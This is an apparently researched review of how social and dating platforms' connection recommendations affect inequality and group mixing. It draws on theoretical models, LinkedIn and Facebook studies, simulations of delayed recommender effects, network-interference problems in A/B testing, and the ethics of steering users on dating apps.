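Suppose the platform recommends one person to each user, and connecting with that person takes no effort. The platform could recommend someone from the user's own group or from the other group.

| Network | Privileged people who get an opportunity | Unprivileged people who get one | Ratio | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 60% |
| Ties that people pay for | 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 64% |
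| Free same-group ties | 88% | 46% | 1.9 | 67% |
| Free cross-group ties | 82% | 64% | 1.3 | 73% |

Cross-group ties help more people because fewer opportunities go unused. With 100 people in each group, there are about 50 spare opportunities, 40 of them held by privileged people. A privileged recipient needs a spare opportunity only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for an unprivileged recipient. Same-group ties therefore use 14 of the 50, while cross-group ties use 26.

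Privileged people have an 82% chance of getting an opportunity with a free cross-group tie, compared with 88% with a tie that carries a cost of 0.07. Avoiding that cost raises their payoff slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82. A free tie with another privileged person would give them 0.88, so a platform that already makes same-group introductions easy would make them worse off by switching to cross-group ones.

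Real platforms are more likely to change the mix of ties than to switch completely to cross-group ones. If the share of free ties that cross groups rose from 20% to 30%, unprivileged people's chance of getting an opportunity would rise by 1.8 percentage points and privileged people's would fall by 0.6. Even with only cross-group ties, privileged people would still do better, because they receive more opportunities from outside the network. Jackson argues for "policy cocktails" that address the economic and social causes of inequality together.

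If recommendations gave everyone two cross-group ties instead of one, the share of unprivileged people who get an opportunity would fall from 64% to about 62%. Privileged people would have no more opportunities to give away, and two of them would sometimes give to the same person while someone else got nothing.

### When the results hold

Without recommendations, a network can increase or reduce inequality, depending on the cost of a tie. Dwork and colleagues prove that inequality must grow without recommendations if the cost is too high for two unprivileged people to form a tie but low enough for two privileged people, which in the worked example means between 0.06 and 0.08. Above 0.08, nobody forms ties. At 0.03, both groups form ties among themselves and the ratio falls slightly below 2.0, even after deducting costs.

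Dwork and colleagues say that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they calculate other cases in which people receive either no opportunities or two. With a tie cost of 0.04, inequality must already be large for them to guarantee that it grows. The starting ratio they need is close to 20 if a quarter of privileged people receive nothing from outside, and below 5 if three quarters do.

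Their result for cross-group recommendations holds even when inequality is less extreme. At the same tie cost, one cross-group recommendation per person is certain to reduce inequality once the starting ratio exceeds about 3. The general theorem requires a large population, a low enough tie cost and an unprivileged group whose members are likely enough to receive nothing.

They also prove that recommending only cross-group ties raises both the average payoff and the payoff of the worst-off person, compared with recommending nothing. This theorem also requires that privileged people seldom go without an opportunity, that the cost lies within a certain range, and that the unprivileged group is no larger than the privileged one, since otherwise there would be too few privileged people to match with. If two policies make the same number of recommendations, the one with more cross-group ties is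 guaranteed to do better only if its share of such ties is sufficiently larger. The theorems prove that suitable thresholds exist but do not give their values, so a platform could not easily check whether it meets them.

The most important assumption is that people accept every recommendation. Dwork and colleagues say that a recommendation can remove only part of the cost of forming a tie, as long as privileged people still accept it. In the worked example, it would have to cut the cost from 0.07 to less than 0.01, because otherwise privileged people could do better by forming a tie with each other at full cost. A platform that only places someone at the top of a list may not save people that much effort. Dwork and colleagues also cite evidence that minority members' connection requests are accepted less often, so real users may refuse for reasons that the model leaves out.

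The efficiency gain also depends on unused opportunities disappearing. A freelancer who is too busy for a small project may let it lapse, but an employer with a vacancy will usually hire someone else. Telling an unprivileged person about the vacancy would then change who gets the job without increasing the number of people in work. This could still reduce inequality, but the platform would have a weaker commercial reason to do it.

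### Inequality that starts from separate networks

Most earlier theories begin with groups that already have separate networks. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2026), in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, study employers who hire through referrals. Referrals can produce better matches, but they put people with few employed contacts at a disadvantage. If people mostly know members of their own group, referrals also make it harder for a disadvantaged group to catch up. Distributing referrals more evenly can reduce inequality and raise future productivity under some conditions.

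The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Filiz Garip make a similar argument about useful practices and technologies. If people are more likely to adopt something when their friends have it, and their friends resemble them, a group that starts ahead can pull further ahead.

Calvó-Armengol and Jackson take the network as given and do not assume that people prefer their own group. They compare groups with identical networks, one of which starts with more members in work. In their basic model, this difference eventually disappears. It can last if staying in the labour market is costly, for example because people have to keep up their skills, and some leave for good. Those who leave no longer pass on job news, so their contacts may leave too. Among 16 people who all know one another, about 10% drop out if everyone starts employed and 68% if everyone starts unemployed.

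A single introduction across groups does little to keep unemployed people from dropping out of the labor market. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson modeled two groups of five people, one employed and one unemployed, joined by one tie. The unemployed person with the tie dropped out 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the rest of that group. The employed person with the tie dropped out 47% of the time, compared with 42% for the other employed people. The tie seems to have raised the employed person's dropout rate more than it lowered the unemployed person's.

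Their analysis of subsidies suggests how a programme with limited resources might do better. In a model network of eight people, they paid two to stay in the labour market and counted how many others stayed. Supporting two people far apart in the network worked best when one active contact was enough to keep most people in. When people needed two active contacts, it was best to support two people who had several contacts in common. A platform might likewise do more by introducing several members of one disadvantaged circle to employed people than by spreading the same number of introductions across many circles, but this is only an analogy because nobody in the model makes new ties.

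If inequality grows only because people prefer their own group or mostly meet its members, as these theories suggest, removing those biases should stop the growth. But in Dwork and colleagues' model, inequality can grow without either bias, so to stop it a platform would have to make cross-group ties easier to form than other ties.

More integration does not help in every model, though. Dwork and colleagues describe a model by the economist Chika Okafor in which the groups start with equal opportunities but one is larger. In it, complete segregation leads to equal results, but partial integration leads to inequality because the smaller group passes more opportunities to the larger one than it gets back.

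The invented population of 70 blue and 30 green people shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone has one spare opportunity and gives it to a random contact. In the network with no green-green ties, where integration is 42%, green people give all 30 of theirs to blue people and get only about 19 in return. Blue people have more connections on average, so each of their green contacts is less likely to receive their opportunity. If both groups averaged eight connections, the exchange would be even at any level of integration. Cross-group introductions are therefore safer for a smaller group if they add to its members' ties instead of replacing them.

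### LinkedIn's experiment with weak ties

An experiment can test whether a platform's introductions lead to jobs at all. Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT analysed changes LinkedIn made to its "People You May Know" algorithm in 2015 and 2019. The company randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the algorithm, which raises questions about consent. Some versions led people to form more weak ties, and others more strong ones.

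The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1973 that weak ties are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to know about the same vacancies. According to Wang and Uzzi, many researchers had used the idea to interpret their findings, but nobody had tested it causally. Comparing people with many and few weak ties would be misleading, since people often add contacts because they are looking for a job, so the LinkedIn team used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment caused.

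They measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people messaged each other. The other was

strength = shared contacts / (contacts of A + contacts of B − shared contacts − 2)

Two people with 500 connections each and ten in common would have a tie strength of about 1%. The team could not observe referrals, so they counted a job as coming through a tie if one person joined a company where the other had already worked for at least a year and the two had been connected for at least a year.

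In correlational data, strong ties appeared more useful than weak ones, but the experiment showed the reverse. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. When tie strength was measured by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful. The best new contacts were therefore people who shared some contacts with a member but seldom exchanged messages with them.

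Of the 20 million participants, only the roughly four million in the 2015 experiment provide evidence on jobs, and nearly all of them were in the United States. The 2019 experiment had over 16 million participants worldwide and recorded two billion new ties, but too little time had passed to follow their effects on later jobs, so the team compared job applications instead. Weak ties led to more applications than strong ties overall, but strong ties led to more in industries that use less software or fewer robots. Participants who saw the altered suggestions were somewhat younger and more active in looking for jobs than other members.

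These results support one assumption of Dwork and colleagues' model, that suggested ties can carry real opportunities. They do not show that cross-group ties do so, because a weak tie need not cross groups. Two white engineers from wealthy families who met once at a conference have a weak tie, while roommates from different social classes may have a strong one. In a network with homophily, suggested ties between people with fewer shared contacts tend to cross groups more often. But the results compare effects by industry, not by class or ethnicity, so they do not show which social groups benefited. If privileged members gained more from weak ties than others did, a platform that promoted weak ties to everyone could increase inequality.

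The comparison between members also cannot show whether the total number of jobs increased. A participant who got a job through a new contact may have taken one that would otherwise have gone to someone outside the experiment, and the effect on inequality depends partly on who that person was.

### Friendships between rich and poor

The best evidence on how ties between social classes relate to opportunity comes from Facebook. *Social capital I* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) reports that among Americans with below-median socioeconomic status, 38.8% of friends have above-median status, compared with 70.6% among Americans above the median.

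In their companion paper, Chetty and colleagues break down the 54% of this gap that does not come from friending bias. Twelve points reflect the kinds of places where each group makes friends, such as richer people making more of their friends at college. The other 42 reflect how many high-status people belong to each group's particular schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods. These shares depend on the order of the calculation. If one removes friending bias first, its share of the gap falls from 46% to 34%, and the share from the make-up of people's schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods rises from 42% to 54%.

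The order matters because the two causes multiply:

share of friends with high status = share of group members with high status × (1 − friending bias)

In a school where half the pupils have high status and friending bias is 10%, 45% of low-status pupils' friends would have high status. Greater mixing produces more of these friendships when bias is low, and reducing bias produces more when there are more high-status people to meet.

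Chetty and colleagues tested the effect of mixing by comparing year groups within the same high school, since the share of pupils from rich families varies from year to year largely by chance. When pupils from the richest fifth of families made up ten percentage points more of a year group, they made up 8.9 points more of the friends of pupils from the poorest fifth. The effect was smaller in schools with more friending bias. Results were similar when they compared pupils born just before and just after the school entry cut-off, who were in different year groups.

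This is good evidence that meeting people from another social class leads to friendship, but pupils in the same year have far more contact than a suggested profile provides. Chetty and colleagues also treat Facebook friendships as a record of real-world friendships and say their data do not show the effects of online networks themselves.

Poor children also tend to have better prospects where cross-class friendship is more common. Across counties, the share of low-status people's friends who are high-status correlates at 0.65 with the adult incomes of children from low-income families. In Minneapolis, where that share is 49%, these children had an average household income of about $34,300 at age 35. In Indianapolis, where it is 32%, they had about $24,700. These incomes had little relationship with how tightly knit a community was or how many of its residents volunteered.

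Families who choose well-connected places may differ from other families, so Chetty and colleagues also used estimates based on children who moved between counties at different ages. If low-status children grew up in counties where their networks were as well connected as the average high-status child's, their adult incomes would be about 20% higher. This is evidence that the places themselves help, but well-connected counties might also have better schools or other advantages. Cross-class friendship remained a strong predictor after the researchers controlled for local income, poverty and segregation, which makes some of these explanations less likely. A platform that added the same number of friendships would still not necessarily raise incomes by 20%.

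These gains do not seem to harm richer children. Among counties with similar shares of high-status residents, children from poorer families had better outcomes where there was more cross-class friendship, and children from richer families did no worse. Richer children did somewhat worse in counties with a lower share of high-status residents, possibly because their schools had less money. Introducing people who already live in the same area would not change that share.

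## Can an experiment measure a nudge's long-run effect?

The effect of a nudge is a difference between two networks, only one of which will ever exist:

effect at time T = measure at time T with the nudge − measure at time T without it

A before-and-after comparison uses the network from when the nudge began in place of the one that would have existed without it, so it counts changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the nudge. Suppose integration in the example population would have drifted from 15% to 18% over three years, and a nudge raises it to 20% instead. The comparison shows a gain of five percentage points, although the nudge produced only two. If integration would have fallen to 12% and the nudge kept it at 15%, the comparison shows no effect. The Twitter study covered only a few weeks, which left little time for drift, but over several years drift could be larger than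 the nudge's effect.

### How a randomised test leaks

A randomised test, or A/B test, gives the nudge to some randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Drift affects both groups, so it cancels out. But the test assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, as *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) explains. Every tie involves two people, so nudging one user can also change another's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

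Suppose an experiment gives half of a site's members a feature that leads each of them to start one extra tie with a random member. Members with the feature gain the tie they start and, on average, half a tie that someone else starts with them. Members without it also gain that half, so the measured difference is one tie. If everyone had the feature, everyone would gain two ties on average, so the experiment misses half of the effect. Giving the feature to fewer people doesn't help. If 10% of members have it, the average gains are 1.1 and 0.1 ties, and the difference is still one.

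Integration can spread from treated to untreated users in the same way. A tie between a treated blue user and an untreated green user is a cross-group tie for both, and the green user may then meet the blue user's friends. The IBM experiment with four recommenders had this weakness because all its test groups belonged to one network.

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated users who post more when their friends do, so a feature that encourages posting also affects friends who don't have it. Where people have similar numbers of friends, a test comparing users with and without the feature measures about 1 − s of the full effect, where s is the strength of this feedback. That is half of the effect at s = 0.5 and a tenth at s = 0.9. Running the test for longer does not help, because the gap between the two groups settles almost at once while the full effect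 keeps building as it passes from friend to friend. When the feature also made users add friends, the test measured a smaller share of the effect the more friends they added.

The recommender itself is a second source of leakage between treated and untreated users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform whose model learns from all users together, so the behaviour of treated users can change what untreated users see. Treating only 10% of users and updating the model in batches reduced the problem but did not remove it, so the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds. Similarly, if treated newcomers accepted more cross-group suggestions, a friend recommender could learn to show them to everyone.

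### Switching recommendations off in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can run the same network with and without recommendations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*. They started from Jackson and Rogers' model, in which people meet strangers and then friends of friends, and added a third phase in which both newcomers and existing members receive recommendations.

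The simulated network starts with two groups of 50 people and mild homophily, equivalent to integration of about 25%. Five people join at each step. Recommendations begin at step 50 and end at step 100, 200 or 400, and the simulation stops at step 400. If nobody leaves, the network has 350 members when recommendations begin, 600 at step 100 and 2,100 at the end. The shortest trial leaves 300 steps to watch the effects fade.

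The researchers compared two recommenders. One suggests a random friend of a friend. The other represents each person's traits as coordinates and mostly suggests the best match. People in the same group have similar traits. In the main version, users accept half of all suggestions, regardless of who is suggested.

Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered homophily, and similarity-based suggestions raised it. The first result agrees with Abebe and colleagues' theorem, since users in this version do not choose by group. In both cases, homophily moved back towards the path it would have followed without the recommendations once they stopped.

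Inequality of degree, the number of ties each person has, followed a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of ties and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of them. Similarity-based suggestions raised inequality throughout, because they favoured people whose coordinates made them a strong match for many others. Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered it at first, but it later rose above its level without recommendations, increasing steeply once the suggestions stopped.

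The increase comes from a gap between older and newer members. Suppose recommendations have given each of 1,000 members 30 ties, so the Gini coefficient is 0. The recommendations stop, and another 1,000 people join and make ten ties each. Even if we ignore the ties that older members gain from these newcomers, the coefficient rises to 0.25. The newcomers have no fewer ties than they would have had if the site had never recommended anyone. They just have fewer than people who joined earlier, so the higher coefficient does not mean that recommendations harmed them or that one group fell behind the other.

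### Ties that a recommendation made reachable

Homophily returned to its original path slowly, partly because of mediated ties. These ties form without a suggestion, but only between people who could reach each other because of an earlier recommended tie. Suppose the platform introduces Ben to Amina, and they connect. Later, Farah joins, meets Ben by chance and gets to know Amina through him, without the platform suggesting her.

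In the simulation, mediated ties made up a growing share of the ties newcomers formed through friends while recommendations ran, and a roughly constant share after they stopped. Mediated ties also reproduced the recommender's bias. About a third of newcomers' other ties through friends crossed groups, compared with a larger share of mediated ties under friend-of-friend suggestions and a smaller share under similarity-based ones.

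To measure their influence, Zhang and colleagues ran a third version in which newcomers could not meet anyone through a recommended tie. They did not simply delete the mediated ties, because that would have left the network with fewer ties overall. The effect then splits into two parts:

direct effect = measure without mediated ties − measure without recommendations

indirect effect = total effect − direct effect

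Without mediated ties, homophily returned to its original path faster. The indirect share of the total effect also grew over time, even after recommendations ended. In Abebe and colleagues' model, closure similarly makes a nudge's effect fade more slowly, because newcomers keep meeting people through ties the nudge created.

A platform's logs would record ties that a nudge caused indirectly as natural growth. LinkedIn's count of connections from suggestions, or Bluesky's count of follows from starter packs, can therefore understate how much introductions have shaped the network.

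### How wrong the usual tests were

Zhang and colleagues knew the true effects in their simulation, so they could check the estimates that a before-and-after comparison and a randomised test would have produced. They included a third measure, clustering, which is the share of a person's pairs of contacts who also know each other.

For clustering and degree, they gave recommendations to a random half of the members. For homophily, they gave recommendations to one of the two groups and used the other as the control. They then tried to correct for interference. For example, they counted each suggested tie between a treated and an untreated person twice for the treated group, because either person could have started it if everyone had received suggestions. They also removed suggested ties from the untreated group's total. The table shows the remaining errors.

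| Measure | Recommender | Before-and-after comparison | Randomised test, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | Friend-of-friend | About right | Effect too small |
| Homophily | Similarity-based | About right | Effect too large |
| Clustering | Friend-of-friend | About twice the true effect | Effect much too small |
| Clustering | Similarity-based | Wrong direction | About right |
| Inequality of degree | Both | Includes a slight natural rise | Inequality under recommendations too low |

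The before-and-after comparison worked for homophily only because homophily would have stayed level without the nudge. Clustering would have fallen anyway as the network grew. The comparison counted this fall as part of the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions, and the fall hid the increase in clustering that similarity-based suggestions had caused.

The randomised test made both recommenders look more equal than they were, and most of its estimates got worse over time. One reason may be that the corrections deal with suggested ties between the two halves but not with the mediated ties that follow. A short test could also miss effects that develop later. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), recommendations affected the network about twice as much late in a run as early on.

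### How much depends on the model

The rise in inequality depends on members keeping their old ties. When Zhang and colleagues made people drop a random tie each time they accepted a suggestion, recommendations no longer left older members with more ties, and the delayed rise shrank. Real platforms probably fall between keeping every tie and dropping one for each new one, since people seldom remove Facebook friends but do stop talking to them.

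The effect on homophily depends on whom people accept. When users preferred people similar to themselves, homophily was higher under both recommenders. The friend-of-friend recommender picked at random and lowered clustering, but a version that favoured people with many mutual contacts raised it sharply. Real recommenders resemble this second version more closely. In the earlier block-model example, requiring more mutual contacts reduced the share of cross-group suggestions.

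The mix of groups can also affect the result. In one run, a 60% majority connected mostly with the minority, while the minority preferred its own members. Friend-of-friend suggestions then made the majority more homophilous and the minority much less so. People in the majority already knew many of their contacts' minority friends, so the friends of friends they hadn't met were more often from the majority.

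Existing members in this model make new ties only through recommendations or when a newcomer connects with them. Zhang and colleagues expect that the indirect effects could be larger if existing members could also meet people on their own. They ran the model on invented data and have not checked it against a real network. The results are good evidence that the usual tests can fail, but a platform can't use them to work out how large its error would be or how to correct it.

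### Randomising whole communities

One way to reduce interference is to give the nudge to whole clusters of connected people, a method proposed in *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013). Most of a treated person's contacts then have the nudge too. In the example where each user starts one extra tie, the test would report

share of the full effect = (1 + share of new ties that stay inside the cluster) / 2

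If 90% of the new ties stay inside, the test measures 95% of the effect. If almost none do, it measures only half, as an ordinary test would.

*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes Facebook's test of a change to Stories, the site's short-lived posts. Randomising individual users revealed no effect on the people who made Stories, because they received replies from viewers in both groups, but randomising clusters of users did reveal one. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) explains that LinkedIn has also run both kinds of test side by side, because a gap between their results is a sign of interference.

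Large networks are hard to divide into separate groups. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019), Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues report that splitting LinkedIn into 10,000 clusters leaves about 80% of the average member's connections outside their own cluster. They instead pick about 200,000 members and give a feature to nearly all of each member's contacts or to almost none of them. This method requires treating some ten million people. It also assumes that only direct contacts matter, which excludes the longer chains that produce mediated ties.

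The effect of a nudge towards integration is especially hard to measure. In Trencséni's simulations, randomising clusters worked well when new friends were friends of friends in the same community, but lost accuracy as fast as an ordinary test when new friends were random members of the site. Clusters built from existing ties will often consist mostly of one group, so a nudge that succeeds in connecting the groups would create many ties between clusters.

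Platforms could avoid this by using places that contain both groups, such as universities or towns. They could also assign newcomers to such places before they have any ties. Using places makes the estimates less precise, because a thousand universities provide only a thousand observations, however many students they have. Trencséni found that analyses that count each user as a separate observation produce false positives far more often than they should.

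### Following arrival cohorts

Randomising by place can also test whether a nudge's effect lasts after the nudge stops. A platform could show a more mixed first list of suggestions to one year's new students at a random half of universities, then follow those students for several years to see whether their own cross-group ties last. The next year's students, who would receive no nudge at any university, could be used to measure the indirect effect in a real network. If they formed more cross-group ties at the universities where the nudge had run than at the others, the likely reason would be that they met people through the older students.

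None of the platform experiments described so far had this design. The nearest example is the Danish study, which followed randomly assigned student groups for four semesters. Einsiedler and colleagues warn that students who agreed to take part may have been more sociable than others. A long study of a platform has a similar problem if the nudge affects who stays. Comparing only the remaining users would then undo some of the benefit of random assignment, so researchers would need to track those who left.

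### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Statisticians are also developing ways to analyse experiments in which treating some people has already affected others. According to the survey *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), most existing methods treat the network as fixed before the experiment, but a nudge changes the network.

*Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (Wang, Bakhitov and Coey, 2024) shows that standard methods can find an effect where there is none if the treatment changes who connects with whom. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of getting the feature and connects with Bo only if she gets it. Bo sends ten messages a week either way. A standard method counts Bo's messages only when he is connected to a treated person, and doubles them because the chance of that is one half. On average, it reports an effect of ten messages, when the true effect is zero. The researchers,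 who work at Meta, correct this by relying on ties that the treatment does not change.

*Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Gao, 2024) uses the network from before the experiment to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through new ties. Gao reanalysed an experiment that offered savings accounts to women in 19 Nepalese villages. Where the effect through ties was significant, the new estimates sometimes had the opposite sign from the original ones.

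These methods could help show whether a nudge leads to jobs or income through the ties it creates. They are less useful for initial nudges, because both need information about people's earlier ties, and many newcomers have none. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) proposes a method that infers how people affect one another from how outcomes change over time, without needing to know the network. But its illustrative example is a treatment that makes an existing tie more influential, not one that creates new ties.

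### Inequality as an outcome

An ordinary test reports averages, which can hide a widening gap. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe how LinkedIn began to measure inequality in all of its experiments. They use the Atkinson index:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / average of x

Here x is each member's result, such as visits or connections, and ε is how strongly the company dislikes inequality. Suppose two members have ten connections each, and a feature leaves one with 16 and the other with four. The average is still ten, but with ε = 0.5 the index rises from 0 to 0.1. This means the company would accept 10% fewer connections in total if the two members had equal numbers.

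The index doesn't require a list of groups, so it can reveal a gap that nobody thought to look for. It can also mislead if a test leaves people out. A feature offered only to active members might help the less active among them, reducing inequality within the test but leaving inactive members further behind. LinkedIn therefore also estimates the effect on the whole site by scaling up the test results and adding everyone who was not in the test.

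Over a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that features with no average effect often helped some members and hurt others, usually unintentionally. In one experiment, which resembled an initial nudge, new members who had previously received no notifications got one or two in their first week encouraging them to build their network. Engagement rose on average and became more equal, because the change mainly helped people who were likely to leave. This result concerns members' use of the site, not which ties they formed or how long those ties lasted.

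Interference is still a problem when the outcome measured is inequality. LinkedIn's method compares individual users and assumes that their results are independent, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulation a test of this kind underestimated inequality of degree. Calculating the index for each university or town and comparing those values would be safer. A platform should also calculate the index within each arrival cohort, so that it does not mistake older members' head start for harm to newcomers. The platform would still have to count cross-group ties separately, because the index does not measure whom people know.

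## What does steering cost users and platforms, and when is it justified?

The gain in integration lasts only if the platform keeps the nudge running, so any drawbacks for users continue too. The most obvious drawback is less relevant suggestions, because each extra cross-group suggestion takes a place on the list from someone the user may have been more likely to add.

### How many weaker suggestions will people put up with?

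Recommenders sometimes show people things they may not like to learn more about their tastes, which engineers call exploration. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) tested how much exploration people tolerate. They asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could add films to a shortlist, and a panel of five recommendations changed to match it. The researchers replaced from zero to all five of these recommendations with exploratory films, picked at random to show the worst harm that exploration could do.

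Participants did not find the recommendations significantly less relevant or helpful when the panel included one or two random films, but their ratings fell when it included many more. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an article about the study, describes a fairly sharp threshold beyond which exploration becomes intolerable.

Exploration is meant to improve later recommendations, once the system knows more of what a person likes. Schnabel and colleagues measured the clicks and other feedback from which a system would learn, because they did not follow participants long enough to see that improvement. Showing a few random films barely changed the amount of feedback, but showing more sharply reduced it, so too much exploration can leave the system with less to learn from.

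Changing a list of ten suggestions from nine blue people and one green to seven blue and three green replaces a fifth of the list, the same share as one film in five. Users might tolerate this more easily than a random film, since the platform can still pick the most suitable green people. But people shown to unsuitable viewers may receive unwanted messages, a problem with no equivalent in the film study.

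New users may tolerate exploration least. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds in data from the film site MovieLens that people with short histories stop benefiting from exploration sooner than people with long ones, so a uniform fairness rule hurts some users more than others. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used language models to judge lists on users' behalf. For users with ten past interactions, the models chose lists without exploration 52% of the time when lists had five items and 62% when they had ten. For users with 50 past interactions, they chose the exploratory lists 73% of the time with five items and 61% with ten.

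This complicates the case for initial nudges, which target people with no history. But the likely reason is that a system with little information about someone explores badly, and its ordinary suggestions are also poor. VK's model, for example, did barely better than guessing for newcomers. Newcomers may therefore lose very little when a platform replaces a few such suggestions.

### Clicks, goals and the health of a platform

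Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that people often click on things they don't want, which makes clicks an unreliable measure of relevance. Their example is Netflix, whose main measure of success was whether people watched films. That measure cannot distinguish someone who enjoys the service from someone who is addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two explanations for why people's behaviour differs from what they say they want. People may misunderstand their own desires, in which case their behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce what they want to change. In one of their examples, which is close to link recommendation, a conference organiser who wants speakers with perspectives that earlier conferences lacked will get little help from a system that learns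 from past invitations.

Their remedy is to ask people about their goals and let them choose between recommenders. Bart Knijnenburg and two colleagues proposed recommenders for "self-actualization" in the same year, and *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* outlines a test of one that supports people's aspirations instead of extrapolating from their past choices. A social network could ask newcomers whether they mainly want to find people they know, people in their field or people unlike their current friends. If it then nudged those who chose the last option toward people unlike their friends, it would be doing what they asked.

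But asking users what they want has limits. Some people will say they want varied company because it sounds good, and then ignore the suggestions. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that past behaviour is a very good predictor of what users will do next. Those who ask for a nudge may also need it least, like the Duke students who volunteered for a random roommate.

Companies could instead justify steering by its benefits to the platform's long-term health, which may mean that people keep using the site, that they are satisfied with it, that attention reaches many users instead of a few, or that groups mix. These goals can conflict. In the study of Facebook's dispute with Google, people in counties whose online ties became more homophilous visited Facebook more often, so a company that measured health by visits would have counted growing segregation as an improvement. A dating site that satisfies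 two users with a lasting match loses them both. And a minority can gain visibility when its members connect mostly with each other, but this reduces mixing between groups.

A platform therefore has to say which of these goals it is pursuing and how much of the others it would give up. It cannot settle this by collecting better data on users' behaviour.

### Dating as the hard case

People have a stronger claim to choose whom they date than to choose who appears in a list of possible colleagues. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) nevertheless argue that dating apps should redesign features that reinforce racial bias, and they believe apps can do so without overriding users' autonomy. But according to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, the researchers also want apps to "consciously and purposefully intervene" in users' intimate decisions.

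How much an intervention limits users' choice depends on the feature it changes. Lefkowitz (2018), in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends*, describes a reporter who found that the app Coffee Meets Bagel showed users only people of their own race, even if the users had stated no preference. Dropping this default takes no choice away from users.

Many matching algorithms use collaborative filtering. Nader argues in *Dating Through the Filters* that this is likely to group people by race, because users' behaviour already follows racial lines. In its summary of the essay, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that perhaps algorithms should not control something as intimate as sexual preference. Yet an app with thousands of nearby profiles has to show them in some order, and any order affects who meets.

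Filters are the hardest case, because the user has deliberately chosen to exclude people. In *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) simulated the removal of a dating site's race filter. The simulated users were Black or white and heterosexual. They searched by whichever trait mattered most to them, dated online and then in person, and left the site when they found a long-term partner or gave up.

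In the model, removing the race filter raised the interracial share of long-term couples from 10.5% to 18.3% but reduced the total number of couples by almost 20%. For every 100 couples before the change, the site would gain about four interracial couples and lose about 24 same-race ones. The losses depend on how soon people give up, and the model does not track those who leave and meet someone elsewhere.

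A milder change kept the filter but also showed people who had not stated their race. This raised the interracial share by 3.4 percentage points with much less effect on users' satisfaction, and could even reduce the number who left after fruitless searches. Removing the race filter was less effective when users could guess someone's race from other traits they could still search by.

Ionescu and colleagues designed the simulation to examine a disagreement over whether a site's design can reduce racial sorting. Hutson and colleagues think it can, while Ashton Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2014 that more chances to meet would not necessarily reduce it, because many people prefer partners of their own race. The disagreement reflects the distinction between meeting bias, which is sorting caused by whom people get to meet, and choice homophily, which is sorting caused by whom they prefer.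 However, research by the sociologist Kevin Lewis suggests that some apparent preference is an expectation of rejection.

Lewis examined the first messages and first replies of 126,134 American OkCupid users over two and a half months. Kiderra, in *Race and Romance, Online*, reports that most people wrote to members of their own race, but were more willing to answer someone of another race than earlier research had suggested. After answering, they were more likely to start interracial conversations. Global Dating Insights' *Racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) puts the increase in interracial exchanges at 115%, compared with similar people who had received no message from someone of another race. The effect disappeared in about a week.

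Lewis argues that people don't message members of other races because they expect to be rejected, which he calls "pre-emptive discrimination", and that receiving a friendly message shows them they were wrong. If he is right, an app could increase interracial contact just by telling users when someone of another race is interested in them. This would respect users' choices better than removing a filter, because it gives them accurate information and leaves the decision to them.

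However, people who answer such a message may already be more open than those who ignore it, and a 115% increase from a low level can still mean few conversations. The effect also faded much faster than that of sharing a room at Berea, which was still visible in students' third year, so an app would have to keep producing these contacts.

According to Lefkowitz, OkCupid told some users that they were highly compatible with people its algorithm considered bad matches, and their conversations were more likely to succeed. An app could promote interracial matches in the same way, but it would be deceiving users about their compatibility, which they rely on it to assess.

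Members of minorities want different things from dating apps. Ionescu and colleagues say that people from an oppressed group may have good reasons to look for partners within it, and Global Dating Insights says it would be wrong to push a conservative Jewish user to date outside the religion. Cross-group contact can also be unpleasant. Wade and Pear (2022), in *A Good App Is Hard to Find*, surveyed 548 young Black men who date men. Those who mainly used Grindr reported more rejection by white men and encountering more attitudes of white superiority than those who mainly used another app, Jack'd. Jack'd users, however, reported more physical objectification by Black men. Because the survey compared different men on different apps, it cannot show that the apps caused these differences. Still, it suggests that a platform should check how people treat one another before it introduces more of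 them across racial lines.

### When same-group ties are useful

Same-group ties can have benefits beyond comfort. Some students of colour found their campus more supportive when they had chosen their own roommate, and a friend in a similar position can be a better source of information. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) analyses when this better information outweighs the drawback of hearing about fewer options.

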